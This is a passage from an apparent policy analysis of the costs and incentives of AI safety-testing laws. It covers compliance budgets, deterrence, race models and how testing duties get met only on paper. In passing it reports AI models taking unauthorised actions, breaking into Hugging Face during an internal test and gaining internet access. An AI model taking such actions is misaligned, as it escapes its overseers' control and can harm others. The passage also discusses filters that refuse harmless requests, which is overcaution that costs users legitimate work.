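| Filters | 1% of serving costs: $89 million | 3% of serving costs: $268 million |
| Refused harmless requests | 0.05% of revenue: $16 million | 0.38% of revenue: $124 million |
| Legal and reporting staff | 5 people at $300,000: $1.5 million | 30 people at $500,000: $15 million |
| **Total** | **about $130 million** | **about $610 million** |

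The high case includes 3% for filters because a developer may need separate ones for biology and hacking. The row for refused requests counts all the revenue from them as lost. That overstates the loss if an older model answers instead, and understates it if frustrated customers leave. The total excludes the cost of protecting the model's weights from theft, which a company would need to do anyway to keep its main asset.

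The total equals 1.5% to 6.8% of the assumed training cost. Excluding the cost of filters and refused requests, the total falls to $25 million to $216 million, or about $6 million to $27 million per model.

These sums look larger when compared with profits. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts the company's adjusted operating income, which excludes several non-cash charges, at $1.62 billion for the first half of 2026. If the second half matched the first, the costs would equal 4% to 19% of the year's adjusted income, although Anthropic's accounts already include whatever it spends on this work. Doubling the half-year figure is also inaccurate because Anthropic is growing so fast, with revenue of $11.6 billion in the second quarter alone.

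Banks have accepted comparable costs. O'Keefe and Frazier cite a 2015 article in which HSBC put its yearly spending on financial-crime compliance at $750 million to $800 million, more than the high case here.

### A small developer near the thresholds

The example here is a hypothetical company with just over $500 million in revenue, enough to count as a large developer under California law. It spends $100 million on training and $150 million on serving customers. The training figure is roughly what 10^26 operations cost in 2023, according to O'Keefe and Frazier. The company releases one model a year in the low case and two in the high case.

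| Cost | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Building benchmarks | Uses existing ones: $0 | 5 at $200,000: $1 million |
| Uplift studies | None | 1 at $2 million: $2 million |
| Running benchmarks | 1 snapshot at $250,000: $0.25 million | 4 snapshots at $250,000: $1 million |
| Testing staff | 3 people at $400,000: $1.2 million | 12 people at $500,000: $6 million |
| Outside assessors | 1 model at $90,000: $0.1 million | 2 models at $500,000: $1 million |
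| Filters | 1% of serving costs: $1.5 million | 23.7% of serving costs: $36 million |
| Refused harmless requests | 0.05% of revenue: $0.25 million | 0.38% of revenue: $1.9 million |
| Legal and reporting staff | 1 person at $300,000: $0.3 million | 4 people at $500,000: $2 million |
| **Total** | **about $3.6 million** | **about $50 million** |

In total, the smaller company would spend 0.7% to 10% of its revenue. Most of the high estimate is for filters, and it assumes the company can only build ones as expensive as Anthropic's first version. Anthropic has published a cheaper method, so a competent team might avoid much of that expense. Tests and paperwork alone would cost 0.4% to 2.6% of revenue, four to five times the large developer's share, because benchmarks and lawyers cost much the same regardless of a company's revenue.

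The EU's duty could apply to a much smaller company, because Article 55 has no revenue threshold. Training with 10^25 operations would have cost about $10 million in 2023, if cost rises in proportion to computing, and it costs less now. A start-up with $20 million in revenue would spend 9% to 65% of that revenue on the same tests and paperwork. At the high end, the tests and paperwork would cost more than training the model.

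The start-up may pay less if it can contest the classification or qualify for an exception from outside testing. Still, these figures support the code drafters' request for a higher threshold. O'Keefe and Frazier likewise warn that using human experts to judge uplift could be affordable for a large company but too expensive for a small one.

### How much of the bill the law adds

For a company that already tested voluntarily, as Anthropic and its main rivals did, the clearest added costs are legal staff, reports and some outside assessment. The two table rows for these items total about $2 million in the large developer's low case and $31 million in its high case, less than 0.1% of revenue. Longer testing periods and extra test runs would add to the total.

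A large developer that had never tested its models would have to pay nearly the full cost. The law therefore adds the least cost for the most careful companies, which is reasonable for a rule meant to raise minimum standards.

Past practice is an imperfect baseline, however. Some companies probably tested voluntarily because they expected regulation, in which case part of that earlier spending was also a cost of regulation. A binding duty can also stop a company from cutting its testing budget when competition gets tougher. The duty then costs the company the money it would have saved, even though its spending doesn't rise.

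### Whether automation will lower the bill

O'Keefe and Frazier expect AI systems to take over much of the work of complying with AI laws. A model can run benchmarks, attack another model to find its weaknesses, watch for incidents and draft reports. It cannot replace human testers where a rule requires them, shorten a fixed waiting period, or do the physical work of a laboratory study.

Testing, legal and reporting staff account for $21.5 million to $165 million of the large developer's bill. If AI halved that cost, the bill would fall by about 8% to 14%. The saving could matter more to a start-up that cannot afford a specialist team.

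O'Keefe and Frazier propose that some laws take effect only once automation makes compliance cheap. In their example, a rule on exporting models that help people engineer pathogens would start after the Commerce Secretary found a tool that could identify such models. The tool would have to cost at most $10,000 per evaluation and wrongly flag or wrongly clear at most 1% of models. This would protect small companies from a duty they could not afford. But O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that the dangerous models might arrive before the tool. Officials would also struggle to verify the 1% error rate, because they would need to compare the tool's results with reliable answers for hundreds of models, and a single good uplift study costs millions.

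Marino and Lane argue that people will not be able to keep up with compliance. They propose one program that continuously inspects an AI system for legal problems and another that fixes them, for example by retraining the model. The first program would need complete, current and trustworthy information, and they note that verifying information from outside suppliers remains an open problem.

Continuous checks also cost money to set up. According to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), they would spare staff repeated requests for logs and reports, but only after the company has invested in monitoring systems and specialists to maintain them.

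Developers' total spending on testing may not fall even if individual tests get cheaper. They need harder benchmarks as models come to do well on the old ones, and more elaborate methods if models can recognise when they are being tested. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires state-of-the-art evaluation, so when automation makes a better test affordable, a developer in Europe may have to run it.

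## Whether expected penalties outweigh the gain from moving faster

A developer that skips two weeks of testing could gain far more than California, New York or Illinois could fine it for a single violation. The European Union's maximum fine is large enough to cancel that gain if the developer expects at least a modest chance of paying it.

### When breaking a rule pays

In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the economist Gary Becker assumed that people break a rule when they expect to gain more from doing so than from using their time and money in other ways. He meant this to cover tax evasion and white-collar crime as well as burglary. Because the authorities don't catch everyone, how much punishment deters people depends on both its severity and its likelihood. An offence becomes less attractive if the punishment is harsher or if a larger share of offenders are punished.

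For a developer that considers only money, the theory implies that skimping on tests pays when

*c* + *d* × *v* > *p* × (*F* + *L*)

On the left, *c* is the testing cost the developer saves, *d* is the number of days it saves, and *v* is the value of a day's lead over its rivals. On the right, *p* is the probability that the authorities catch and sanction the developer, *F* is the fine, and *L* is any other loss, such as damages, lost customers or a ban on selling the model.

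Under the formula, a rare large fine deters as much as a frequent small one if the expected penalty is the same. But Becker notes that people with experience of the courts generally think the probability of punishment matters more than its severity. That is plausible for companies too, since executives may expect to leave before any fine is imposed. Becker also allows for other influences, such as a person's willingness to do something illegal, so a developer that cares about safety may test even when the expected penalty is smaller than the gain from skipping the tests.

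### A two-week lead

Suppose testing costs $20 million and delays a release by 14 days, and each day's lead is worth $10 million. The cost is within the $6 million to $27 million per model estimated earlier for a large developer's tests and paperwork. The delay is half the 20 business days (four weeks) in the European code's example, assuming the company can do some testing while it prepares the launch. Skipping the tests then saves $20 million plus 14 × $10 million, or $160 million. For now, *L* is zero.

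California's maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, so a company that gained $160 million by moving faster would still be $159 million ahead even if it were certain to pay the penalty. In New York or Illinois, where later violations can cost $3 million each, the company would have to commit 54 violations before its fines matched the gain.

The EU can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. With turnover of $50 billion, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion, which outweighs the gain if *p* is above about 10.7%. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and $16.8 billion in the third quarter, so its total for the year will be about $50 billion if the fourth quarter only matches the third. Alphabet, Google's parent company, already had $350 billion in revenue in 2024. If the Commission counted the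 whole group's turnover, the maximum fine would be at least $10.5 billion, and a 1.5% chance of paying it would outweigh the gain.

The Act bases the maximum fine on turnover from the previous financial year, which favours fast-growing companies. If a developer's turnover rose from $5 billion to $50 billion in a year, the maximum fine during that year would be $150 million, slightly less than the gain in the example.

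Changing the other assumptions also makes a large difference. Each row of the table changes only the assumptions listed in it and keeps turnover at $50 billion.

| Change to the example | Gain from skipping | Chance of a sanction needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| No change | $160 million | 10.7% |
| A day's lead is worth $1 million | $34 million | 2.3% |
| A day's lead is worth $50 million | $720 million | 48% |
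| Testing delays the release by 28 days | $300 million | 20% |
| The fine is a third of the maximum | $160 million | 32% |

Nobody knows the value of *p*, because the Commission has not yet fined a developer for weak testing. Officials would have to discover the violation, decide to pursue it, and defend the fine if the company appealed. If each step had a 50% chance of success, *p* would be 12.5%, barely enough to deter the company even at the maximum fine.

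The example also leaves out the delay if testing reveals a danger that the developer has to fix. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance of finding a danger that takes two months to fix, roughly the time between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5. At $10 million a day, that adds an expected $150 million to the cost of testing. Skipping the tests would then save $310 million, and *p* would have to exceed 20.7% for the expected penalty to outweigh the saving. Because the saving grows with the chance of finding a danger, a company that suspects its model is dangerous has the strongest financial reason to skip testing.

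### What a day's lead is worth

The $10 million is the least certain number in the example. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $127 million a day in the second quarter of 2026 and $183 million a day in the third. If all that growth had come one day later, the company would have lost about $55 million in sales. At the 11% adjusted operating margin that Mowshowitz gives for the third quarter, that is about $6 million in profit. The lost profit could be higher, because a company that has already committed to paying for staff and computers saves little when it loses a sale. It could also be lower, because much of the growth would probably have happened without a new model.

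A lead is worth less if it is short or if customers buy from several developers. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) argued in June that Anthropic's lead could be fleeting and that a single developer was unlikely to take the whole market.

On the other hand, a lead could grow if a better model helps its developer build the next one. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as claiming that the company will lose to its rivals unless it achieves such self-improvement. Executives who believe that may value each day saved at far more than the profit it brings. If they valued it at $106 million, skipping 14 days of testing would be worthwhile even if the company were certain to receive the maximum EU fine.

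### Repeated violations and withdrawn models

A company that keeps skipping tests is more likely to get caught, but its expected penalty can still be smaller than its gain. Suppose it skips tests for four releases in a year, gaining $640 million in total, and officials have an independent 5% chance of discovering each omission. The chance that they discover at least one is 18.5%. If the company would then pay a single $1.5 billion fine, its expected penalty is about $278 million.

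The result changes if one discovery leads officials to examine the other releases. If they found all four omissions and could impose the maximum fine for each, the expected penalty would be about $1.1 billion. The code requires signatories to keep test records, which would make such a review possible. No court has decided whether the Commission could impose the maximum four times.

Taking a model off the market could cost as much as the fine. A company with $50 billion in turnover takes in about $137 million a day. If the model brings in half of that and a quarter of the model's sales are in Europe, a 90-day European ban would cost about $1.5 billion in sales. With the fine, the total sanction would be about $3 billion, and a 5.3% chance of it would outweigh the $160 million gain. The loss would be smaller if customers switched to the company's older models.

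A ban encourages testing only if testing makes a ban less likely. In June, US export controls led Anthropic to shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even though government testers had approved Fable 5 days before its release, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported that the shutdown frustrated cybersecurity and technology customers.

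An unpredictable regulator can frighten developers but give them little reason to test, because it may also sanction those that test properly. If the probability of that is *q*, the right side of the condition becomes (*p* − *q*) × (*F* + *L*). Suppose officials would sanction 15% of companies that skip tests and 5% of those that run them. With a $1.5 billion fine, testing reduces the expected penalty by only $150 million, so skipping tests is still more profitable even though *p* is well above 10.7%.

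### A model of the race between rivals

So far, we have treated the value of a lead as fixed, but it depends on what rivals do. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which several teams try to build the first extremely powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of skill minus safety wins. The winner's AI works safely with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

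A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own.

In the simplest case, *n* teams know nothing about anyone's skill, including their own. Skill is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and *μ*, and every team chooses the same safety level, *S*. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*, raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *S* × *e*, so the team gains *εSe*/*μ*. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case the cut adds *ε* to the risk of disaster, for an expected loss of *ε*/*n*. The gain and loss balance when *S*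 = *μ*/(*en*). If that number is above 1, the teams choose full safety.

More rivals and greater enmity therefore lead to less safety in this case. Safety rises with *μ*, because cutting corners helps less when differences in skill are large. Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for teams that know more about each other. With *μ* at 2 and *e* at 1, the chance of disaster is:

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
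|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own skill | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% |

The surprising result is that teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's skill, including their own, because a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners on safety. Publishing benchmark scores could therefore intensify a race by showing developers how close they are to each other. However, publishing safety results also lets outsiders put pressure on careless developers.

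The percentages are not forecasts. The model has one race with one winner, while real developers release many products and share the market. It also assumes that a disaster wipes out everything the winner hoped to gain, whereas a real company may bear only a small share of the harm. It leaves out regulators, customers who avoid unsafe products, and safety research that makes an AI more useful. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge other simplifications, such as giving every pair of teams the same enmity. The model is most useful for showing how companies that all fear a disaster can still take risks because they are more afraid of losing the race.

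### Why a common rule costs each developer less

Suppose two developers must each decide whether to run the tests in the earlier example. The table shows one developer's gain or loss, before any penalties, compared with what it would have if neither tested. It leaves out customers' losses from waiting for better models and the benefits of avoiding a disaster.

| | Rival tests | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
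| Developer tests | −$20 million | −$160 million |
| Developer skips | +$140 million | $0 |

A developer that tests alone pays $20 million and gives its rival a 14-day lead worth $140 million. If both test, each pays only the $20 million, because both lose the same 14 days. Similarly, in the race model, raising every team's safety by the same amount lowers every score equally, so the winner doesn't change.

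Even under a common rule, a developer that skips tests gains $160 million whatever its rival does, so the expected penalty must be at least that high for both. If it is, obeying the law costs each company one-eighth of what testing would cost it if its rival did not test. A company can therefore sincerely ask for a binding rule while refusing to follow the same rule on its own.

Developers would find it hard to create such a rule privately. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally challenging and need government support. Any rule would also leave out some rivals. In November, Amodei said American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*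 (2026). A single 14-day delay would use up 4% to 8% of that lead, but repeated delays could add up if Chinese developers didn't wait too.

### What developers did in 2026

In February, Anthropic dropped a pledge that matched the most expensive cell of the table. Its old policy required it to stop training a model that reached a given threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe, according to Semafor. Co-founder Jared Kaplan said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Firstpost. He also said that stopping wouldn't help anyone. The theory predicts this change, since no law penalised Anthropic for weakening the pledge and the company could have lost its position by keeping it.

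Six months later, developers did stop some work. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Anthropic then disclosed that it had paused some training and cyber evaluations after its own models took unauthorised actions, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company paused again from September 20 to October 1, halting all training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access.

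If the September pause delayed a release by the same 12 days, it would have cost OpenAI about $120 million at $10 million a day. No regulator had fined the company or ordered it to stop. Fortune (2026) reported that some in the industry credited an open letter in which more than 1,100 employees of four leading developers asked the US government to help create a way to slow AI development if necessary. But the pauses also followed containment failures, and another break-in could have brought lawsuits and harsher regulation. The pauses show that a developer will stop after an alarming incident, but they are weaker evidence of what it will do when a test is merely inconvenient.

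Anthropic said in its October prospectus that it might delay, restrict or abandon a release if its evaluations showed a need for more testing, and warned that this could hurt its competitive position and customer relationships, EconoTimes reported. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects, which gives its directors some freedom to accept such losses. Still, Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, urged investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target.

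Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did. But on November 30, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next generation of models from November to January. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic would use the time to protect the models' weights and improve their alignment, and would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January. The company was also holding back general releases of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved, and moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work.

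Anthropic's six-week delay would cost $420 million at $10 million a day. Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay, so it is better evidence of voluntary restraint than the summer's pauses. It doesn't fit the view that developers respond only to fines, but it may fit the race model. In that model, when teams know each other's skill, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by enmity, up to full safety. A company with a lead of a few months can therefore delay for six weeks and remain ahead. It is uncertain whether Anthropic had such a lead, since Mowshowitz thinks it had struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter.

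Amodei also asked Congress for mandatory tests by government agencies or licensed outside organisations, and for limits on training or deploying models whose safety had not kept up with their capabilities. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that stopping AI development completely is neither feasible nor desirable. His September essay says that coordinated slowing would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage. This is the saving shown in the table, although slowing everyone could also help the leader stay ahead. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slowdown, and questions whether the industry should police itself. Amodei's motives matter less if Congress gives that job to an independent regulator.

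### Reputation, staff and customers

Companies often argue that they have stronger reasons to be careful than the threat of any fine. Amodei says many recruits joined Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates. He sees a similar effect among customers and the media, and says Anthropic has at times given up revenue or much of its lead to serve its mission.

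Even a small loss of customers could matter more than a state fine. Suppose a developer expects a 50% chance that a journalist or employee will reveal that it skipped its tests. To offset the $160 million gain, the scandal would have to cost the company $320 million, or 0.64% of an annual revenue of $50 billion. Losing a few dozen senior researchers to a rival might cost as much.

The evidence that customers impose such costs is mixed. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, yet Mowshowitz describes the third quarter as weak for Anthropic compared with OpenAI, partly because users disliked several of Anthropic's models and were impressed by OpenAI's. OpenAI might have done even better without the incident, but customers did not abandon it. A developer can also lose business for being too strict. Anthropic's prospectus warns that its dispute with the Pentagon, which began because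 Anthropic kept limits on military use, could damage its reputation and lead customers to delay or cancel purchases, as Nolan reported.

Customers also complain about safeguards that get in their way. Besides loosening its biology filter, Anthropic advertised in September that some users of its new models would see about 60% fewer cyber interruptions. OpenAI warned that its own safeguards might stop legitimate work, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Fewer false alarms are an improvement if the filters still stop attacks, but ordinary customers notice the interruptions and cannot easily judge how well the filters work.

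Investors' reactions are hard to read too. ABC News reported that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the training delay. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reported that the final prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month when trading began eleven days earlier. This was apparently the same delay, so the rise doesn't show that investors reward caution, only that the announcement didn't cause a panic.

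Staff have better information than customers or investors, and the 1,100 who signed the open letter showed that many are willing to press for caution publicly. But an employee may not know that another team skipped a test. The threat to a developer's reputation works best when someone with access can establish what happened, through a court case or an outside audit. If California's attorney general proved that a developer had broken its own published promise to test, the company might lose more from the damage to its reputation than from the $1 million penalty.

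## How a testing duty can be met on paper

A developer can file every document a testing law requires, without lying, and still learn little about what its model can do. It can set a threshold that only it can interpret, give the model an easy test, or bring in outside testers a few days before launch. These practices are hard to punish because an honest company in a hurry might do the same things.

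### Thresholds that only the company can interpret

Suppose a company's framework commits it to adding safeguards to any model that gives attackers "severe" help, and an uplift study finds that novices complete 40% more of a practice task with the model than without it. The company can call that severe or not without contradicting its framework. If the framework had set the limit at 25%, the company would have to add the safeguards or openly change its policy.

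Most real frameworks are vague, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, from the nonprofit SaferAI, scored twelve companies' frameworks in December 2025 on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Most used phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development. Several measured their risk against competitors', so the whole industry could loosen its standards together.

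The researchers also calculated that a company copying the best practice among the twelve on each criterion would score 54% overall, three times the median.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score with every best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides and who checks) | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks (safeguards and monitoring) | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

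The gap is widest for governance, where a company could improve without any new science. Companies have less to copy from each other in risk analysis, which suggests that part of the vagueness reflects real uncertainty.

A company with a low score may still test well, because Stelling and colleagues scored what each framework promises, not what the company does or how well the promised measures work. One member of their team also helped define the ideal they measured against. The individual scores are out of date, since OpenAI has published a new framework and Anthropic has rewritten one of its thresholds. The frameworks' vague wording still matters for SB 53, because a prosecutor would struggle to prove that a company broke a promise to act "as appropriate".

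### The allegations against OpenAI

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53. It based its complaint on the wording of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which required safeguards against a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research once the model's cyber risk reached "High". OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High, but the group said OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards.

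OpenAI called the wording "ambiguous", according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). It said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that can also work alone for long periods. Proxy tests and internal experts had indicated that GPT-5.3-Codex could not, though the company said it had no definitive way to measure this. The Midas Project countered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had topped benchmarks for autonomous work. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the original text did not look ambiguous to him.

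OpenAI had set out its reading of the rule in the safety report it released with the model, the same document in which it applied the rule. A company can narrow a promise this way without formally amending it. In OpenAI's defence, it wrote in its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold, so the rating was a precaution. If California punished a company for not meeting the duties triggered by a cautious rating, other developers would have a reason to wait for proof before rating a model High.

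The group made a second set of allegations in September. OpenAI had published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to comply with the law. In it, the company said it would place each new model in one of three risk tiers for cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The system cards for GPT-5.6, its preview version and GPT-6 Astra mention no such tiers, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explained how its practices fit specific regulations.

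The facts are easier to establish here, since anyone can check whether a system card contains a tier. The legal question may depend on whether OpenAI promised to publish the tiers or only to assign them, which it could have done privately. The omission may be mostly clerical for hacking, because OpenAI published an assessment under its older framework and gave Astra the highest rating, "critical". But the Midas Project says the older framework has no assessment of loss of control, so there may be no substitute for the missing tier for that risk.

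In February, the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the first alleged violation especially embarrassing because the law requires so little.

### Tests that get too little out of a model

Testers can understate a model's ability by giving it too few attempts at each question. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of writing a working exploit for each software flaw in a test. With one attempt per flaw, it will score about 10%. With ten independent attempts, it will score about 65%, because the chance of failing ten times in a row is 0.9^10, or 35%. An attacker can usually see whether an exploit works and try again, so the higher figure is closer to the real danger. If the company's threshold for new safeguards were 50%, it would have to add them after the ten-attempt test but not after the one-attempt test.

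The answer format can matter as much. In its report on o3, a model released in April 2025, OpenAI gave o3 and its predecessor o1 the same score, 59%, on a virology troubleshooting test in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which built the test, later ran both models in a harder format that requires every correct answer. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) report in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that o3 scored 44% and o1 35% in this format. Scores on the easier version may have reached a ceiling that hid the improvement.

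SecureBio published its recommended format only after the o3 report came out, so OpenAI was not avoiding a known standard. But a similar result could have legal consequences now, because the European code's exception from outside testing for "similarly safe or safer" models depends partly on benchmark scores. A developer that used an easy format could mistakenly claim the exception in good faith.

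Harder tests also cost more. EquiStamp, a company that evaluates models, was asked to build a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark using serious, unpublished security flaws. Chris Canal, who runs the company, told Axios in July 2026 that one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). At those prices, twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million. A developer that keeps using the old benchmark saves this money and can still report that it tested for hacking.

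### Tests that finish too late

SB 53 sets no minimum period between testing a model and releasing it, so a company could finish testing on Thursday and launch on Friday. If the testers found a danger that took three weeks to fix, executives would have to cancel a launch that customers and staff were expecting.

The European code gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for testing. In 2025, outside evaluators got about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). Because evaluators first have to set up their tools, one week of access leaves less than a quarter of the testing time that four weeks would. If setup takes three days, a team with five business days has two left for testing, while a team with 20 has 17.

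Axios reported that by July 2026 some testers were getting days to test a model, down from weeks. They often had to share one connection to the model, with a cap on usage. Suppose four teams equally share a connection that allows 200,000 tokens a minute. The 500-task benchmark in the earlier cost example needs 500 million tokens, so each team would need almost seven days, running continuously, to complete that benchmark alone.

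Neither source shows how common such short periods are. Charnock and colleagues drew on public reports and discussions with experts rather than a representative sample, and Axios relied on what some testers said. Both Claude models also came out before the Commission could enforce the testing duty.

More time has drawbacks too. A developer may keep changing a model during the four weeks, so outsiders may test something quite different from what customers get. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluator Apollo Research, argues that release is no longer the important barrier, because a misaligned model could do harm during training or internal tests. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during an internal test, so even a perfect evaluation just before release would have come too late to prevent it.

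### Reports with the useful parts missing

Reed and colleagues examined how much a reader can learn from published test results. They checked the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM, a checklist for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. Two analysts judged most of the tests independently, all three researchers settled disagreements, and the companies could comment before the assessment was final.

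Of the 23 criteria in the comparison, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were met only in part, and seven were not met by any report. No report showed a sample question with an answer, fully described how the testers had drawn out the model's abilities, or stated what result would have proved the company's conclusion wrong.

These omissions can change how a reader understands a score. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its own earlier models. When the researchers added human experts' scores, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and about the same on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test. Anthropic described a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons but showed none of them, so readers could not tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a procedure.

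All three reports predate STREAM and were among the most detailed of their time, so other companies probably told the public less. One of the researchers was also STREAM's lead author. Some reporting has since improved. In the Mythos Preview card, for example, Anthropic gave the scores it would have considered notable on several tests.

Developers sometimes have good reasons to withhold details. But when a company redacts its framework, as SB 53 allows, the public can't tell whether a deleted paragraph contained a recipe for a pathogen or an embarrassing result. STREAM sensibly gives a company credit for sensitive details it withholds if a third party vouches for them.

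Officials can run into the same problem. In his complaint against OpenAI, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that the company answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The messages described some security incidents only in general terms. OpenAI told Boone that it had engaged constructively with his office and published detailed technical and independent reports since the incident.

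### How much outside testers can see

The European code requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without defining it in detail. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels:

- *Black-box access*: testers send the model requests and read its answers, with little other information. They may get a version without safeguards.
- *Grey-box access*: testers also see some of the model's internal calculations, can train it further on their own data, and get substantial information about how the company built and tested it.
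- *White-box access*: testers can examine and alter the model's internal workings, and get comprehensive information.

A tester with black-box access who gets a poor answer may not know whether the model lacks the ability or has it but did not show it. With grey-box access, the tester can train the model on a few relevant examples and see whether the ability appears.

The researchers think black-box access, the lowest level, matches what the code calls "best practice", one of the standards it accepts as appropriate. They consider it suitable for minor updates and low-risk models, and recommend more access for a big jump in capability. A company could still argue that it had met the code by offering only black-box access for a major release, and the AI Office would have to explain why that was not enough.

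Deeper access also creates risks for the company, because a tester might leak trade secrets or a way around the safeguards. Staff have to supervise the visit as well. Other industries handle similar problems with temporary accounts, secure reading rooms and confidentiality agreements. These measures cost money, but they weaken the argument that a company cannot safely show outsiders more than its model's answers.

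Outsiders also need to know what the company's own tests found. When METR evaluated an OpenAI model, OpenAI told METR that the evaluation's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. This was better than nothing, but METR could not check it without seeing those results.

### Assessors who depend on the company

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators have to stay on developers' "good side" because developers give them access voluntarily. He thinks this explains the short testing periods and usage caps. Evaluators can face this pressure even when developers don't pay them. METR assessed Mythos 5.2 without payment, but it could not have done so if Anthropic had refused it access.

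The best evidence on what happens when companies pick their own auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They left about half under the old system. For the other half, they made several changes at once:

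- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They sent independent engineers to repeat a random sample of the measurements.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors in the reformed system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The plants they audited also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the worst polluters cut the most.

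This evidence is unusually strong because the plants that got the new system were picked at random. Some auditors worked under both systems and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from finding more honest people. But the experiment did not measure how much each change contributed, and a government that copied only the random assignment of auditors might get a much smaller effect.

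Several conditions that held in Gujarat do not hold for frontier AI. An engineer can measure a chimney's emissions and compare the reading with a legal limit, but no law sets a limit on how much a model may help with biological weapons, and two competent teams can get different scores from the same model. Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and many auditors, whereas perhaps 5 to 15 companies make frontier models and few organisations can test them rigorously. Choosing at random among three assessors, one of which already works for a competitor, would achieve little. The regulator in Gujarat could also close a plant, so an honest bad report had consequences that SB 53 does not provide for.

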